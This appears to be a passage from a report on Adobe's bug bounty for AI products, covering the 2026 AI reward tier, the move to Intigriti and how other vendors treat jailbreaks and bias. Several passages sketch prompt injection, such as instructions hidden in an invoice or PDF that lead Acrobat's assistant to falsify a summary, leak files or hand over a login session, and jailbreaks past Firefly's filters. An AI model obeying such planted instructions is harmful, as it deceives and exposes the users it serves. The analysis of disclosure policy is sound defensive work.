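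Wang and colleagues name eight companies that had published material about their progress on the commitments or otherwise discussed it: the seven that signed in July 2023, and Salesforce. Adobe is not on the list, though the list may be incomplete. Adobe had mentioned its signature in the 2024 case study about provenance, but the case study did not explain how the company was meeting the reporting commitment.

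For the first anniversary of the commitments, Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review* asked the seven original signatories what they had done about each promise, and six replied. Adobe was not included because it had signed two months after them.

A progress report would not have guaranteed Adobe a better score, since Salesforce claimed credit for its bounty and still got zero, but it would have helped readers check the claim. Wang and colleagues praise an Anthropic web page that lists each of the company's commitments beside what it has done, though they note that the page does not prove Anthropic met them.

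They suggest that companies publish such a report six months after signing. For Adobe, that would have been March 2024, a few weeks after Jones's test and before the expansion. Adobe could have cited the HackerOne contest and said which of the two routes it planned to take, but it would have had to admit that it had not yet announced a standing bounty for Firefly. Without a report, the reviewers had to match the promise to a bounty announcement that did not mention the White House.

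## New AI rewards and a new platform in 2025 and 2026

Adobe's public bounty program still covered Firefly and Content Credentials in November 2025, almost a year after the period that Wang and colleagues reviewed. Adobe aimed to send researchers a first reply within one business day and to assess each report within two. Its summary of the program had no separate rules for AI, but Adobe added such rules in May 2026.

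### A year without AI figures

At the end of 2025, Adobe published a review of its bounty (Adobe, 2025). Adobe credited researchers with helping it resolve "countless vulnerabilities", congratulated the ten who had earned the most Hall of Fame points, and described the events it had attended. The review doesn't include the number of reports, the total paid or any figures on AI.

Adobe had disclosed more in July 2024, when Ventura gave report and payment totals for three months of the private bounty and said that 96% of reports had met the company's response standards. The post thanking researchers gives no such statistics, so readers can't tell from it how many flaws, if any, outsiders found in Firefly in 2025.

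Some of the year's events involved AI products. Firefly, Adobe Express and Adobe Stock were among six products in the final of HackerOne's 2024 Ambassador World Cup, held in 2025. Adobe received more than 180 submissions from over 80 hackers but did not break them down by product. Adobe also worked with HackerOne on bounty challenges for four products, including GenStudio, which uses generative AI to make marketing material. At the Nullcon security conference in Goa, however, the targets were Adobe Learning Manager and ColdFusion, according to Nullcon's *Live Bug Hunting*.

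### The AI Bonus Tier

On May 11, 2026, Adobe announced an "AI Bonus Tier", a third level of rewards exclusively for AI-related findings. Researchers could now earn up to $15,000 for a critical flaw in a listed AI product. In 2024, Crouse had reported a maximum of $10,000 for Firefly and Content Credentials. Adobe said that finding flaws in AI features takes special skill and that it wanted to attract researchers with that skill. It did not mention the White House commitments.

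Adobe listed twelve AI features that researchers could test. Three were Firefly's image, video and custom models. The others included AI editing in Lightroom, Acrobat tools that turn documents into presentations and podcasts, and AI assistants in Acrobat, Express and Photoshop. All twelve were in web applications, and Adobe planned to add mobile and desktop products during the year.

The assistants make prompt injection a more realistic threat than it was for Firefly in 2024. Acrobat's assistant reads documents, which often come from strangers. Someone could hide instructions in an invoice, and an assistant that followed them might give the reader a false summary or reveal text from another file.

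Custom models, which customers train on their own images, make leaks more serious. If a toy maker trained one on unreleased designs, a flaw that let a competitor generate pictures with that model could expose the designs, even if the competitor never saw the original files.

Content Credentials were not among the twelve features. The ordinary bounty had covered them since 2024, so a researcher who found a way to forge one could presumably still report it. But Adobe did not say whether it would pay the AI rate if the forged credential came from Firefly.

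Adobe also gave researchers more help than in 2024, when it had mostly referred them to a general list of risks for language models. It linked to public documentation for the AI features and described the attacks that interested it most, "from prompt injection to model abuse".

### Whether unsafe model behavior can earn a reward

"Model abuse" could mean several things, such as making Firefly draw something its filters should block or using Adobe's models without paying for them. Adobe also invited researchers to study "model behavior under adversarial conditions", which seems to cover jailbreaks but not bias, because bias involves no attack.

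The new rules included a list of AI exclusions, which should show whether jailbreaks, harmful output or bias were eligible. Adobe promoted the list as a way for researchers to know the limits before they start testing. The announcement did not include the list or any examples from it, so eligibility is unclear from the announcement alone.

Adobe's other published material suggests a narrow scope. In June 2026, Adobe was still asking on its *bug bounty* page for security vulnerabilities that may affect customers' security or privacy, and it promised the highest payments for the greatest security impact. This is only modest evidence about the AI tier, because the page's payment chart covered the first two tiers but not the third, and Adobe may not have updated the page.

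A jailbreak that made an assistant reveal a customer's files would probably have qualified, since that is an ordinary breach of confidentiality. A jailbreak that produced only a gory picture was probably no more eligible than it had been in 2024.

### The live hacking event in Miami

Ten days after the announcement, Adobe was due to hold a live hacking event on AI flaws at the Ekoparty security conference in Miami. Ekoparty scheduled the testing for May 21 and set aside the next day for Adobe to assess the reports and meet the researchers. Prizes would go to the three people with the most valuable findings that matched the OWASP Top 10 for Large Language Models, the list Adobe had used in 2024. The prizes included noise-canceling headphones and a Lego version of a Monet painting.

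Until June 30, participants could also earn an extra 10% on eligible reports about Adobe Stock, Lightroom Web and Workfront, which would have been worth $1,500 at the new maximum of $15,000. The bonus did not cover Firefly. Workfront, a project management tool, was not on the list of twelve AI features, but AI findings in it would also earn the AI rate, so the list was probably not exhaustive.

With the prizes tied to OWASP's list, a researcher with a striking set of stereotyped portraits would have had trouble competing for the headphones.

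### From HackerOne to Intigriti

Adobe moved its bug bounty program to Intigriti, another company that hosts such programs, on September 1, 2026. Adobe said it wanted to give researchers a great experience and continue to grow its community. It did not criticize HackerOne or connect the move with AI. Intigriti did mention AI. In its announcement, *Intigriti named new provider for Adobe's Bug Bounty Program*, Barlow (2026) wrote that security testing must keep pace as AI changes how companies build products. This general sales point explains little about why Adobe switched.

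Researchers who had sent reports through HackerOne before September did not have to resubmit them, and Adobe promised to honor any rewards it had originally offered, presumably including those for AI flaws.

It is less clear what happened to the AI tier for new reports. In its launch notice on Intigriti, Adobe welcomed researchers and gave the starting date but did not mention AI. By November 30, Adobe was offering these rewards, in dollars, on the program's public page:

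| Severity score | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, 0.1–3.9 | 150–300 | 100–250 | 75–100 | 0–100 |
| Medium, 4.0–6.9 | 300–1,500 | 250–1,000 | 100–500 | 100–200 |
| High, 7.0–8.9 | 1,500–7,500 | 1,500–5,000 | 500–1,500 | 200–500 |
| Critical, 9.0–9.4 | 7,500–10,000 | 5,000–7,500 | 1,500–3,000 | 500–750 |
| Exceptional, 9.5–10.0 | 10,000–15,000 | 7,500–10,000 | 3,000–5,000 | 750–1,000 |

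None of the four tiers on Intigriti is labeled as an AI tier, so Adobe could have put Firefly in any of them. The $15,000 maximum is the same as in May, but it now applies to the most severe flaws in any Tier 1 product. Ekoparty told researchers that Adobe would pay for AI findings "as tier 3", meaning the AI tier on HackerOne. Intigriti numbers its tiers differently, so its $5,000 maximum for Tier 3 does not show that Adobe cut its AI rewards.

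The public page does not show which products belong to which tier or which flaws Adobe excludes, and Intigriti asks visitors to log in. Without an account, readers cannot tell whether the AI scope and exclusions carried over. This is a small obstacle for a researcher who wants to test Firefly, since Intigriti says an account takes two minutes to create. But the page is less useful to outsiders checking Adobe's promise than the earlier blog post, which named the products.

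The public rules also suit security vulnerabilities better than unsafe model behavior. A harmful picture that scored zero for severity would still earn nothing. A report must be reproducible, which can be difficult with a generative model because the same request may get past its safeguards once and fail the next five times.

Adobe pays one bounty for multiple reports that share a root cause. If fifty different wordings got past the same Firefly filter, Adobe could reasonably treat them as one flaw. If it instead decided that each wording needed its own fix, its rule for repeated patterns would allow full payment for the first two reports and only acknowledgment for the rest.

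Adobe gives its most detailed instructions for account takeovers. Someone who breaks through the barrier between two customer organizations can earn the full bounty for the attack's severity, while someone who can take over only one account at a time gets less credit for the takeover itself. These rules could apply to AI features. For example, if hidden instructions in a PDF made an assistant hand over one reader's login session, Adobe would probably treat the result as a single-account takeover. The public rules have no comparable instructions for judging a model's output.

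### How Adobe compares with other AI vendors

Other companies' exclusions are the best available guide to what Adobe's exclusion list might contain. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, tracked changes to vendors' disclosure policies until August 2025. In the paper's latest version, revised in January 2026, 36% of the 264 vendors had no channel for reporting flaws and only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies.

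The vendors that did mention AI varied widely in which flaws they accepted. Of the 14 policies that addressed prompt injection, ten accepted reports of it. Only three of 11 accepted jailbreaks, and ten of 22 accepted harmful or insecure output. Every policy that addressed unauthorized access to data through an AI system accepted reports of it. The numbers are small, but one would expect this pattern from security teams, which are comfortable with a flaw when they can name the security rule it breaks.

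Adobe could also use the vendors' reasons for rejecting jailbreaks. Google argued that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing jailbreaks completely may not be feasible. OpenAI said that problems with models often cannot be fixed directly. Adobe could apply Google's argument about sessions to a gory picture that only the person who requested it will see. The argument is weaker for a realistic fake of a politician, since the harm begins when the user shares it.

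A bounty can pay for reports of bias. The travel company Skyscanner gave researchers a sample query for testing its AI for bias. But Piao and colleagues found that only 5% of vendors accepted reports about content safety, which includes discrimination, toxic content and misinformation. Those subjects accounted for 41% of the publicly reported AI incidents involving companies in the sample. Piao and colleagues recommended that vendors at least track such problems through dedicated reporting channels, but did not conclude that bounties should cover them.

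Piao and colleagues placed Adobe among 29 "AI integrationists", along with Amazon, Apple and Nvidia. These companies added AI to their existing policies, usually by listing products or types of flaw, and had no separate program, rewards or evaluation method for AI. This fairly describes Adobe's bounty in 2024 and 2025.

The May 2026 tier went further, with its own prices, guidance and exclusions. These features are closer to what Piao and colleagues found at nine "active supporters", including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic. Adobe would not have needed to accept jailbreaks to join that group, since Google belongs to it and rejects them.

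Its rewards were unusual too. Piao and colleagues found 33 bounties that published their rewards for AI flaws, and 20 of them paid the same for AI flaws as for others. Nine paid more for AI flaws than for most others of similar severity, and four paid less. None paid more for an AI flaw than for the worst conventional one. If Adobe's ordinary maximum was still $10,000 in May 2026, its AI tier broke that pattern for a few months.

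### Whether the new tier would pass the test Adobe failed

Wang and colleagues did not score the 2026 tier, so how it would score can only be inferred from their criteria. Adobe had failed their indicator for a dedicated bounty because company-wide programs did not count.

The AI tier comes closer to meeting the indicator. It covered Firefly's image models, and Adobe publicly explained its purpose and how to take part, as the indicator requires. But it was one tier of a company-wide bounty, and a strict reviewer could fail it for that reason alone. A more lenient reviewer could consider it effectively a separate program because it had its own products, reward amounts and exclusions.

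Even then, the tier would have to reward reports of safety issues. If Adobe excluded jailbreaks and harmful output, the tier was a better-paid security bounty for AI products and should fail. If Adobe accepted them, the lenient reviewer would have a good case for a pass. The announcement does not show which is true, so Adobe would probably fail again for lack of public evidence, although its program had improved. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that yes-or-no indicators can leave out valuable information, as one would here.

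The case for a pass weakened after Adobe moved to Intigriti. A reviewer checking the public rules in late November 2026 would have found no AI tier and had to rely on a May announcement about a program on a platform Adobe no longer used.
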